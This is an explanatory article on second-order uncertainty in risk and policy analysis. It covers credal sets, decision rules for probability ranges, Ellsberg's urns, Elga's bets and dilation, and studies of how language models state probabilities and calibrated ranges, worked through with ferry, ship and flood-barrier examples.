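# Second-order uncertainty in AI-generated risk and policy analyses

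## What a single probability leaves out

Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about what a probability or other estimate should be. It arises wherever evidence is thin or experts disagree, so it affects much of the work behind risk assessments, forecasts and cost-benefit analyses. Analysts, including some in government, now ask AI language models for these kinds of estimates and recommendations. They usually ask for a point estimate, a single number with no range, which leaves no room to express doubt about the number.

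Two hypothetical briefings for a transport ministry both put the chance of a serious accident next year at 10%. One concerns an established type of ferry route, and its estimate comes from records of 400 route-years, 40 of which included a serious accident. The other concerns battery fires on a new class of ship that has never sailed, and its estimate is the average of three experts' guesses of 1%, 4% and 25%.

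The two estimates respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an accident happens in the first year. The ferry estimate rises from 40 in 400 to 41 in 401, or 10.2%. If the three guesses in the ship briefing had equal weight, Bayes' rule shifts most of that weight to the expert who said 25%, and the estimate for the following year rises to 21%. A ministry that saw only "10%" twice could not have known which estimate would be more stable, or that a fire test on the new ship would be worth paying for while another year of ferry records would add almost nothing.

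The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (how far it favors one hypothesis over another). A single probability expresses balance. Evidence can also be balanced either because there is too little of it or because there is plenty that conflicts.

### First-order and second-order uncertainty

Even if all three experts had agreed on 10%, nobody would know whether the ship would catch fire. This uncertainty about the outcome, given the probability, is first-order. Second-order uncertainty is about the probability itself, such as whether it is closer to 1% or 25%.

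Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, so more knowledge would not remove it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data. First-order uncertainty is roughly aleatoric and second-order uncertainty roughly epistemic. The match is inexact because, when the unknown is one fixed quantity, such as the weight of a particular bridge, an ordinary distribution over its possible values already represents the missing knowledge. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) points out that a second order becomes necessary when the quantity to estimate is itself a probability.

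Specialists also define the older terms in contradictory ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give an example in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment*. A learner has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1, and cannot choose between them. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement consider it maximal here, because the candidates are as far apart as possible, while those who measure it by the number of models still possible consider it close to minimal, because only two remain.

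In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute by using the terms "first-order" and "second-order". When a language model answers a question, they define first-order uncertainty as the randomness in the question itself, for instance because it has several correct answers, and second-order uncertainty as everything else. Their example asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which was held jointly in England and Wales. A model that gives each country 50% may have good grounds to think them equally plausible, or it may have no grounds for any judgment. Yang and colleagues call the first case indifference and the second ignorance, and the probabilities are the same in both.

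### A distribution over probabilities, or a set of them

According to *probly* (2026), the most prominent way to represent second-order uncertainty in machine learning is a distribution over distributions. For a yes-or-no event, this is a curve over the possible probabilities, from 0 to 1. A common choice is the Beta(α, β) distribution, which has mean α/(α+β) and variance αβ/((α+β)²(α+β+1)). Beta(40, 360), which would suit the ferry records, has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The three ship guesses, equally weighted, have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

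The width of a distribution over possible probabilities is hard to learn from outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, though the second is much wider. The probability that each distribution gives to a single "yes" is its mean, so both get the same score whether or not the event happens. Because each real question resolves only once, a model trained on outcomes alone gets no useful signal about width. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a small model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, to match the outcomes as well as the spread of human forecasts on the site Metaculus and of prices over time on the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, the learned variance predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the confidence that language models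 stated.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all treated as compatible with the evidence, with no weights attached to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the ship fire, these are 1% and 25%. The chance of no fire runs from 75% to 99%, because the upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite.

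The same idea extends from probabilities to costs and benefits. Write P for the credal set, p for one distribution in it, and f(ω) for the amount gained or lost if outcome ω occurs. Then:

lower expectation of f = the smallest value of Σ p(ω) × f(ω) over all p in P

upper expectation of f = the largest value of Σ p(ω) × f(ω) over all p in P

If a fire would cost 200 million euros and no fire costs nothing, the expected loss has these bounds:

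lower: 0.01 × 200 = 2 million euros

upper: 0.25 × 200 = 50 million euros

The averaged probability gives 20 million and omits both ends of the range. Theorists usually add every weighted average of the set's members to the set. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, prove that this doesn't change the lower and upper probabilities of each answer, since an average never falls outside the range of the numbers averaged. Someone who keeps the set declines to say which expert deserves more trust.

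The classic argument for using sets of probabilities comes from an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function fits both preferences if people maximize expected value, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. Putting a distribution over the unknown proportion does not help, because an expected-value maximizer would average it into a single probability for blue. A credal set, with red at exactly 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, allows both preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people apply a rule of thumb suited to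 a world in which whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, and some experiments found this pattern of preferences to be rarer than its fame suggests.

A set can also leave out information that a distribution would keep. The range "1% to 25%" does not show that two of the three experts' estimates are at the bottom of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two representations in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They took one collection of predictions from the same neural network, treated it once as an equally weighted distribution and once as a set of intervals, and tested both on 14 benchmarks. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the formula that turned each representation into a single uncertainty score.

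Whichever form an analyst picks, a wide spread can come from differences that don't matter to the question. Manchingal and colleagues asked five fine-tuned variants of Llama-3.1-8B what families make for Diwali, where the right answer was "special holiday meals". The probability of "special" as the first word ranged from 0.029 to 0.938, even though the variants gave the same answer, because they differed in whether they capitalized the first word.

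### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. An analyst who wants the chance of a ship fire can therefore ask "Will there be a fire?" and read the probability of the token "yes". The analyst can also ask the question a hundred times and count the "yes" answers, or ask the model to state a percentage.

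*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can match the facts well while its stated confidence does not, or the other way round. Wagner and Abend (2025, revised May 2026) make the strongest case for distinguishing the two in their position paper *Express Your Doubts*. They argue that, in principle, only stated probabilities are sound estimates of events in the world, unless someone trains a separate estimator for the purpose.

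The paper's example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that simply continues text will reproduce how often people write "heads", which is a poor guide to how often the coin lands heads. People mention a banana's color when it is green, for example, but not when it is yellow. A model trained to give correct answers has a different problem. The best guess about the next toss is always heads, so a good guesser should give the word "heads" a probability near 100%. As the model gets better at guessing, its token probability moves further from 60%. The accurate answer matches the number the analyst wants only when the question asks for the probability itself.

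The argument also applies to sampling, because the frequency of an answer over many runs approximates its token probability. Reading just one run creates a further problem. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that reproduces public opinion about the shape of the Earth. In about one conversation in ten, it would assert with full confidence that the Earth is flat.

The abstract of the conference version, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls stating probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", while the abstract of the May 2026 preprint calls it, more mildly, "a theoretically sound method". In both, the claim is about what each method aims at. Wagner and Abend concede that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to the models' reasoning and knowledge, which training can improve.

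Studies have not settled which method works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favor stated numbers, others that favor token probabilities, and others that favor agreement among samples. It also shows that the best method can depend on how the methods are measured, even when the answers stay the same. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), models exchanged probabilities about which move to make. Sampled probabilities worked better than stated ones with GPT-4.1-mini and about as well with the newer GPT-5.4-nano. The methods can also be combined. A model that states "95" could have written other digits, each with some probability, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses those probabilities to refine the stated figure. With Qwen3-32B, this worked better than either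 stated numbers or token probabilities alone.

None of the three methods captures second-order uncertainty by itself. Wagner and Abend use the term "second-order prediction" for stating a probability, but they mean a prediction whose content is a probability. A model that states "10%" for both the ferry and the ship has made two such predictions and left out everything that distinguishes the cases. An analyst cannot reliably recover the missing range by asking ten times and measuring the spread of the answers, because a model may repeat "10%" every time about a ship on which experts differ by a factor of 25.

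### Where an analysis loses uncertainty

The ship briefing began with three guesses and ended with a single figure, 10%. A person or a language model can drop uncertainty from an analysis at any of five points between the first guesses and the final figure.

1. Eliciting. The question asks for one number, so an expert who would have said "somewhere between 1% and 10%" answers 4%.
2. Pooling. The analyst combines 1%, 4% and 25% into 10%. Three experts who all said 10% would have produced the same figure. Manchingal and colleagues describe the same loss in ensembles of language models, where members that each favor a different answer can have the same average as members that agree on a hedged one.
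3. Multiplying through a model. Suppose a fire has a 20% chance of reaching the passenger decks, with defensible values from 5% to 50%. The point estimates multiply to 2%. The low ends multiply to 0.05% and the high ends to 12.5%, a ratio of 250 to 1.
4. Writing up. The range goes into an appendix and the summary has "a risk of about 2%", or an adjective.
5. Recommending. Suppose a better sprinkler system pays for itself only if the chance of fire is above 5%. At 10% the advice is to buy. Two of the three experts put the chance below 5%, and a briefing can print all three guesses in full and still give its advice as though 10% were a known fact.

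Some of these losses are easier for a reader to repair than others. A reader can still find a range in an appendix, but nobody can work back from a pooled 10% to the three guesses behind it. If an analysis began with the average, even a careful write-up can't recover them. Some losses are harmless because they don't affect the decision. If the sprinklers paid for themselves at any chance above half a percent, all three experts would favor buying them, and the ministry could ignore their disagreement.

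### Good calibration can hide lost disagreement

Calibration, the usual test of a forecaster, measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster can pass this test without showing which probabilities new evidence could easily change.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives an example involving X-rays. A model looks at scans of injured bones and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. In one hospital, every such scan is ambiguous. In another, half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell which is which. Half of the patients need casts in both hospitals, so the model is perfectly calibrated in both. However, only the second hospital could remove all of the uncertainty by using a better model or a better doctor.

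Suppose the ministry receives 200 briefings, each putting the risk of an accident at 10%. In 100 of them, the estimate rests on long records, and the risk really is 10%. In the other 100, it rests on conflicting guesses, and the risk is actually zero in 60 cases and 25% in 40. About 20 accidents will happen, as forecast, so the forecaster's record will look faultless. Yet the ministry will have spent as much on each of the 60 nonexistent risks as on each of the 40 serious ones.

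A forecaster can also report second-order uncertainty and still be badly calibrated. For example, a forecaster might report every disagreement among the experts, with ranges such as 30% to 50%, for events that happen one time in ten. Wider ranges would not help this forecaster, just as better calibration would not have helped the ministry in the earlier case.

Ahdritz and colleagues can tell their two hospitals apart by getting a second independent opinion on each scan. The two doctors will often disagree if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear. A single outcome per case can't reveal this difference, however many cases there are. The researchers acknowledge that their method is limited because some outcomes, such as what becomes of a patient, occur only once. Most events in a policy analysis are like this. The new ship will have only one first year, and whether or not it burns,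 the result won't show if 10% was a solid number or the average of three guesses, which readers can learn only from the evidence that went into the briefing.

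## A flood-barrier decision with three conflicting experts

A coastal town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier costs $10 million and would prevent a flood that would otherwise do $100 million of damage. At most one such flood can happen during the barrier's life. If its probability is p, going without the barrier has an expected loss of p × $100 million, while building costs $10 million whatever p is. The two are equal at the break-even probability of 10%, above which building is better.

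The town asks three experts, who put the probability at 2%, 4% and 30%.

### Three averages and two answers

The arithmetic mean of the estimates is 12%, which is above the break-even probability and favors building. The median is 4%, which is below it and favors not building. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds (the cube root of their product). The odds are 2/98, 4/96 and 30/70, or 1/49, 1/24 and 3/7. Their geometric mean is 1/14, which corresponds to a probability of 1/15, or about 6.7%, and also favors not building.

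All three formulas are defensible. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one expert has the correct probability and the town has no idea which. The median keeps one extreme estimate from determining the result. The geometric mean of the odds compares estimates by the ratio of their odds, so moving from 2% to 4% counts about as much as moving from 15% to 26%.

The case for building under the arithmetic mean depends on a single expert. If the third expert had estimated 24%, the mean would have been 10% and the two options would have tied. A language model that receives the three estimates and returns either "12%, build" or "7%, do not build" has calculated correctly, but its reader cannot see that the answer depended on the choice of formula.

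### Decision rules for a range

The town could instead keep the estimates as a credal set from 2% to 30% and use a decision rule designed for such sets. Building has an expected loss of $10 million throughout the set, while not building has an expected loss of between $2 million and $30 million.

| Rule | Which options it keeps | Result for the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Any option with the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the set | Both |
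| Maximality | Any option, unless a single rival has a lower expected loss for every probability in the set | Both |
| Interval dominance | Any option, unless a rival's highest expected loss is below its lowest | Both |
| Maximin | The option whose highest expected loss is smallest | Build (10 against 30) |
| Maximax | The option whose lowest expected loss is smallest | Do not build (2 against 10) |
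| Minimax regret | The option whose largest regret is smallest | Build (8 against 20) |

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best available option at a given probability. If the true probability is 2%, a town that builds has spent $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, a regret of $8 million. If it is 30%, a town that does not build faces an expected loss of $30 million that it could have avoided for $10 million, a regret of $20 million.

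*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018, the preprint of a 2007 article) compares all of these rules except minimax regret. E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there is a third. Suppose the town could also build a half-height barrier for $6 million that would halve the damage. Its expected loss is $7 million at 2%, $11 million at 10% and $21 million at 30%. At every probability, either the full barrier or no barrier is better, so the half-height barrier is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because it beats the full barrier at 2% and beats having no barrier at 30%. Troffaes considers such cases a reason to prefer E-admissibility, since a random choice among the other options can beat an option that is maximal but not E-admissible. A coin toss between the full barrier and no barrier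 has an expected loss $1 million below that of the half-height barrier, whatever the probability.

Maximin is sensitive to how the analyst measures results. The table uses total losses, but cost-benefit analyses often measure each option against doing nothing. On that scale, not building scores zero by definition, while building has an expected net benefit of between −$8 million and +$20 million. The worst case for building is below zero, so maximin now favors not building, even though only the baseline has changed. Minimax regret, E-admissibility and maximality give the same answer with either measure because they depend on differences between options.

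Under maximin, a single outlier can also determine the decision. If 99 experts said 2% and one said 11%, a town that applied maximin to total losses would still build. A town that used minimax regret would not, because its largest possible regret would be $8 million if it built and $1 million if it didn't.

Troffaes does not name a best rule overall. As evidence accumulates and the set of probabilities shrinks, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance keep fewer options. Maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. That suits an official who has to act today, but a reader cannot infer the strength of the evidence from a firm maximin recommendation. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who built his theory on E-admissibility, lets decision-makers use their values to choose among the remaining options. A town that fears ruin more than waste could then build the barrier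 and state that reason openly.

### What finding out would be worth

Suppose the town gives each expert a one-third chance of being right. If it has to decide now, it builds, at a cost of $10 million. If a study could first show which expert is right, the town would build only if the answer were 30%, and its expected cost would be:

(1/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 10) = $5.33 million

The study is therefore worth up to $10 million − $5.33 million = $4.67 million. This is its value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

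A briefing that gives only "12%" leaves this out. If 12% were an established fact, the study would be worthless because there would be nothing to learn about the probability. The town would still pay up to $8.8 million for a perfect prediction of whether the flood will happen, but that figure would be the same whether the 12% was well established or an average of conflicting guesses.

The whole $4.67 million comes from the dispute over the third expert's estimate. A study that showed only whether 30% was correct would be worth just as much, because the town would not build at either 2% or 4%, even though one is double the other. If the barrier cost $1 million, all three experts would favor building it, and even a perfect study of the probability would be worth nothing. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, an article addressed to risk analysts, objects to official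 guidance that urges them to describe uncertainty about probabilities, because doing so often has no value of information.

The calculation requires weights, which a credal set does not supply. If the first two experts split the remaining weight equally, the study is worth nothing when the third expert has no weight. Its value peaks at about $5.2 million when the third expert's weight is 26%, then falls back to zero as the town becomes certain of that expert's 30% figure. An analyst unwilling to assign weights can still report that the study is worth between zero and about $5.2 million.

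### The case for one number

A precise Bayesian gives every event one exact probability and chooses the option with the best expected value. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied such probabilities to betting. On this view, your probability for a flood is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the flood comes. If your prices break the laws of probability, an opponent can use them to build a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses you money whatever happens.

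Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, takes the Bayesian view of cases like the town's and treats uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a number that you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. He shows that consistency requires you to use the mean for a single event when no further information is coming. If the three experts get equal weight, the town's probability is 12%. The spread of their estimates doesn't affect this one choice, so the town should build, just as it would if centuries of records had established the 12%.

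Uncertainty matters even to someone who needs only the mean, because it affects how the mean is calculated. In *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, Moon (2026) considers a planner who makes small changes to spending on many policies and wants the highest expected welfare. The planner needs only the posterior mean of each policy's benefits and costs, which is the average after combining the estimate with what is known about policies in general. Calculating it requires knowing how noisy each estimate is, because noisy estimates should move further toward what is typical than precise ones. In an application to 127 policies, spending rules based on adjusted means had positive estimated effects on welfare, while the rule that used the raw estimates had negative ones.

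### Ellsberg's urns and the case for a range

Besides the three-color urn, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn I contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. Drawing a ball of the winning color earns $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which color they bet on, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whether the winning color was red or black. As with the three-color urn, no probabilities fit these preferences, since red and black would both have to be more likely in Urn II than in Urn I.

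Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. He reports that the pattern barely changed when people could first see a few balls from Urn I, half of them red and half black. He also reports that several sophisticated people, including L. J. Savage, stood by their choices after he showed them the conflict with the standard axioms of rational choice, which Savage had formulated.

His explanation fits the barrier closely. People respond to what he calls ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of their information. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if experts disagree about it. He suggests that people weigh their best estimate against the worst estimate they consider reasonable, and choose the option with the highest value of:

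ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected payoff)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the town's confidence in its best estimate. Suppose this estimate is the median, 4%. Without the barrier, the weighted loss in millions is 4ρ + 30(1 − ρ), which is below 10 only if ρ is above about 0.77. A less confident town would build the barrier, even though its best estimate is well below the break-even probability.

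Ellsberg anticipated the Bayesian objection that this rule counts the worst cases twice, because the best estimate already takes them into account. He imagined someone replying that they would happily use the best estimate to bet pennies, but that they know how little evidence it rests on and want more protection when the stakes are high. Ellsberg argued only that nobody was entitled to dismiss this attitude as irrational, not that it was correct, and he admitted that he shared it.

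Doubts about exact probabilities predate Ellsberg's urns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces them to John Maynard Keynes, who denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value. Economists mostly followed Ellsberg in studying how people choose, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the resulting models. The best known is Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 version of the maximin rule.

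Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce make the stronger claim that thin or conflicting evidence can make an exact probability unreasonable, however capable the person assessing it. Joyce argues that people with incomplete evidence should use the whole set of probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. Walley, in his 1991 book on statistical reasoning, replaces de Finetti's single price with the highest price at which you would buy a bet and the lowest at which you would sell it. With a range of 2% to 30%, the town would pay up to $2 million for insurance against the $100 million loss, and would sell the same insurance for no less than $30 million. Between those prices it could decline to do either, whereas a town with an exact probability of 12% would buy at any price below $12 million, sell at any price above it, and be indifferent at exactly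 $12 million.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this freedom to decline leads to bad choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is worse no matter what happens. Anyone with an exact probability would take at least one, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But a person whose range runs from 10% to 80% may refuse A because it is a bad bet at 80%, and then refuse B because it is bad at 10%.

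The flood-prone town could make the same mistake. Suppose a neighboring private port offers it $20 million to promise to pay $100 million if the flood comes. As the flood probability rises from 2% to 30%, the deal's expected value falls from +$18 million to −$10 million, so E-admissibility allows the town to refuse. The barrier's expected net benefit rises from −$8 million to +$20 million over the same range, so the town may refuse that as well. Yet accepting the deal and building the barrier would leave the town $10 million better off than doing neither, with or without a flood.

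Elga considers and rejects several ways to rule out the double refusal. One is for the town to act on the midpoint of its range, 16%. He replies that evidence too vague to support an exact probability is also too vague to support an exact price. Another proposal is that choosing narrows the range, so that refusing Bet A makes you more confident that the event will happen. By that logic, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident of rain, even though you have learned nothing about the weather. A third proposal is that your later choices must fit your earlier ones. Then someone who has just refused Bet A would have to accept Bet B, while someone offered only Bet B could refuse it, although both have the same beliefs and the same money at stake.

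Levi had already accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, and he saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin, under which people who can foresee their own choices don't refuse both bets. Once you hold Bet A, taking Bet B replaces a possible loss of $10 with a certain gain of $5, so a maximin chooser who looks ahead takes both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point but objects that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

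Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that without those assumptions, people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether conclusions about belief follow from problems with choice. Even if there were no good rule for making decisions with ranges of probabilities, that would show only that some choices are hard. If it showed that probabilities must be precise, the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be ranked.

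The town can also avoid the double refusal by considering the insurance deal and the barrier together. If its analysts list all four combinations from the start, every rule in the table except interval dominance discards "neither", because "both" is $10 million better at every probability. Interval dominance compares only the ends of the ranges, and the ranges overlap here, so the analysts would first have to remove any option that does worse than another whatever happens, as Troffaes does. The risk of a double refusal is greater when two departments each receive their own analysis and neither knows about the other's decision.

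### When learning widens the range

Another objection to credal sets is dilation, in which new evidence makes a range of probabilities wider. The philosopher Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim, X, that you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The coin lands with "X" facing up. This side is heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your probability for heads should now equal your probability for X, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Before you looked, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. The range would have widened just as much if "not X" had landed facing up.

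White finds this absurd. The inscription seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads, and if you know you will have a range of 0 to 100% whichever side you see, it seems you should already have that range.

Defenders reply that the inscription is relevant for everyone except a person who gives X a probability of exactly 50%. Suppose that X is the claim that the flood will come, and that the town's three experts all give heads 50% before they look at the coin. After seeing "X" they give heads 2%, 4% and 30%, and after seeing "not X" they would give it 98%, 96% and 70%. They now disagree about something they used to agree on, but nobody has reasoned badly. The example also shows that White's second complaint is wrong, because each expert's original 50% is the average of that expert's two possible later probabilities, so nobody's opinion has shifted in a predictable direction. When X could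 have any probability, the lowest and highest probabilities for heads are the same after either inscription, but the underlying sets of opinions differ, because whoever is most confident of heads after one inscription is least confident after the other.

Dilation can still be costly under maximin. Before anyone looks at White's coin, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50. After looking, a maximin chooser faces a worst case of −$10 and refuses the bet. A maximin chooser who foresees this would pay up to $2.50 not to look. By contrast, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for a precise Bayesian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele have since recovered part of Good's result for imprecise probabilities.

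These examples show why an analysis shouldn't be judged by the width of its ranges. A range can widen after a competent study, and a narrow one may reflect symmetry, as with the unexamined coin, instead of a large body of evidence. A range can also be too wide to be useful. If it starts at 0 to 100%, Bayesian updating on ordinary evidence leaves it there, because the set of starting opinions behind it always includes some so extreme that the evidence barely changes them. Walley answered that ranges stopping just short of both ends can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

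Ranges are also harder to grade than exact probabilities. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Such rules exist for exact probabilities, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem showing that none exists for imprecise ones.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides have reasons to want all three estimates in the briefing, even though they disagree about how to decide on the barrier. The value of a study and the case for delay both depend on how widely the estimates differ. Suppose the study takes long enough for a tenth of the flood risk to pass. Waiting then costs about $1 million on average, mostly because the town might be unprotected while the true risk is 30%. The study is still worth about $3.7 million. If the risk were firmly established as 12%, the town would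 gain nothing by waiting for the study.

The spread also matters when several risks share a cause. A second town might have the same three estimates, with the same expert right about both towns and the floods otherwise independent. If each town's flood probability were known to be 12%, the chance that both flood would be 1.4%. With the three estimates equally weighted, it is 3.1%, because both towns are at high risk if the third expert is right. After a flood in the first town, the probability for the second then rises from 12% to about 26%. Howard (1988) gives a similar example with nuclear plants, where one plant's failure can sharply raise the probability of failure that must be assigned to another.

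All three experts regard the two floods as independent, but averaging their probabilities makes the floods dependent. Defenders of credal sets sometimes count this against averaging. A precise Bayesian considers the dependence correct, because the first flood is evidence about which expert to believe. On either view, an insurer covering both towns would need each expert's separate estimates.

Readers may also trust the experts differently from the analyst. If the first two experts share the remaining weight equally, building is better whenever the third has a weight above about 26%. A council member who gives the third expert a weight of one-fifth gets a probability of 8.4% and should vote against the barrier, while a colleague who gives that expert a weight of one-third gets 12% and should vote for it. If they also value the outcomes differently, averaging can override preferences they share.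 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 proof by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that, when members of a group differ in both probabilities and values, no compromise between them is sure to respect every preference they all share, unless it simply adopts one member's probabilities and values.

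## Asking one model for a range

An analyst who suspects that a point estimate leaves out too much can ask the language model for a range instead. Researchers have tested two versions of this request. In FermiEval, a test from October 2025, models give ranges around rough numerical estimates. Yang and colleagues ask models for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question.

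### FermiEval

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that few people could look up but many could estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 of these questions from Science Olympiad, a US school competition, and kept 500 of them for testing. Each answer is recorded as a power of ten, so the answer to the pennies question is 13, meaning roughly 10¹³, or ten trillion.

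The models had to give a range that would contain the answer with a stated confidence of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. They gave it as two whole numbers, the powers of ten at the bottom and top of the range. They could reason briefly first, but the instructions limited the whole reply to 256 tokens. The main results are for three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok (the paper's list of models has Grok-3-mini, but its table of scores has Grok 4 Fast).

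The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average, whereas a well-calibrated model's would contain it 99% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game, since a range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ would contain every answer in the test. Epstein and colleagues therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which penalizes both width and misses:

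score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true answer)

L and U are the ends of the range, and α is the share of misses that the requested confidence allows, which is 0.10 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. The distance is zero if the answer lies inside the range. FermiEval measures everything in powers of ten, and lower scores are better. Three possible ranges for the pennies, where the answer is 13, would score as follows:

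| Range | Score as a 90% range | Score as a 99% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 2 | 2 |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ | 6 | 6 |
| 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1 + 200 = 201 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if both contain the answer. But a narrow range that misses the answer scores far worse than a wide one that contains it, especially if the forecaster claimed 99% confidence. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe, with the remaining probability split equally above and below it.

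GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was 238. A miss adds 200 points for each power of ten, and roughly a third of the answers fell outside the range, so the misses must have averaged about three powers of ten. A few very large errors could account for much of that average.

### Widening the ranges afterwards

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a consistent way, an analyst can correct them without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues use a conformal adjustment, which learns from questions with known answers how much wider the ranges need to be:

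1. For each of these calibration questions, measure how far the true answer lies outside the model's range. If it lies inside, the number is negative.
2. Sort the distances and find the one that matches the requested confidence. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, this is the 496th smallest.
3. Move both ends of every new range outward by that distance. If the distance is negative, the ranges were too wide and now shrink.

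The adjustment brought all three models close to their stated coverage. At the 99% level, it cut GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score by 54%, from 238 to 109. The average fall for the three models was 59%.

The corrected ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence level implies, but the correction widens every range by the same amount, so it cannot show which estimates are especially doubtful. In the ferry example, the ministry would get wider ranges for both the ferry and the new ship, but no better idea of how the two differ.

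*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that scales with the width of the original range. Suppose the calibration questions show that the corrected range should extend twice the original width on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 42% with a range of 40% to 44% then becomes 34% to 50%, and the same estimate with a range of 37% to 47% becomes 22% to 62%. The correction therefore preserves any information in the original widths about which estimates were less certain.

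Both versions guarantee coverage only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. An economic forecaster may have hundreds of suitable resolved questions. An analyst assessing a ship that has never sailed would have to borrow questions from other subjects and hope that the model was similarly overconfident on those.

### Why the ranges barely widened

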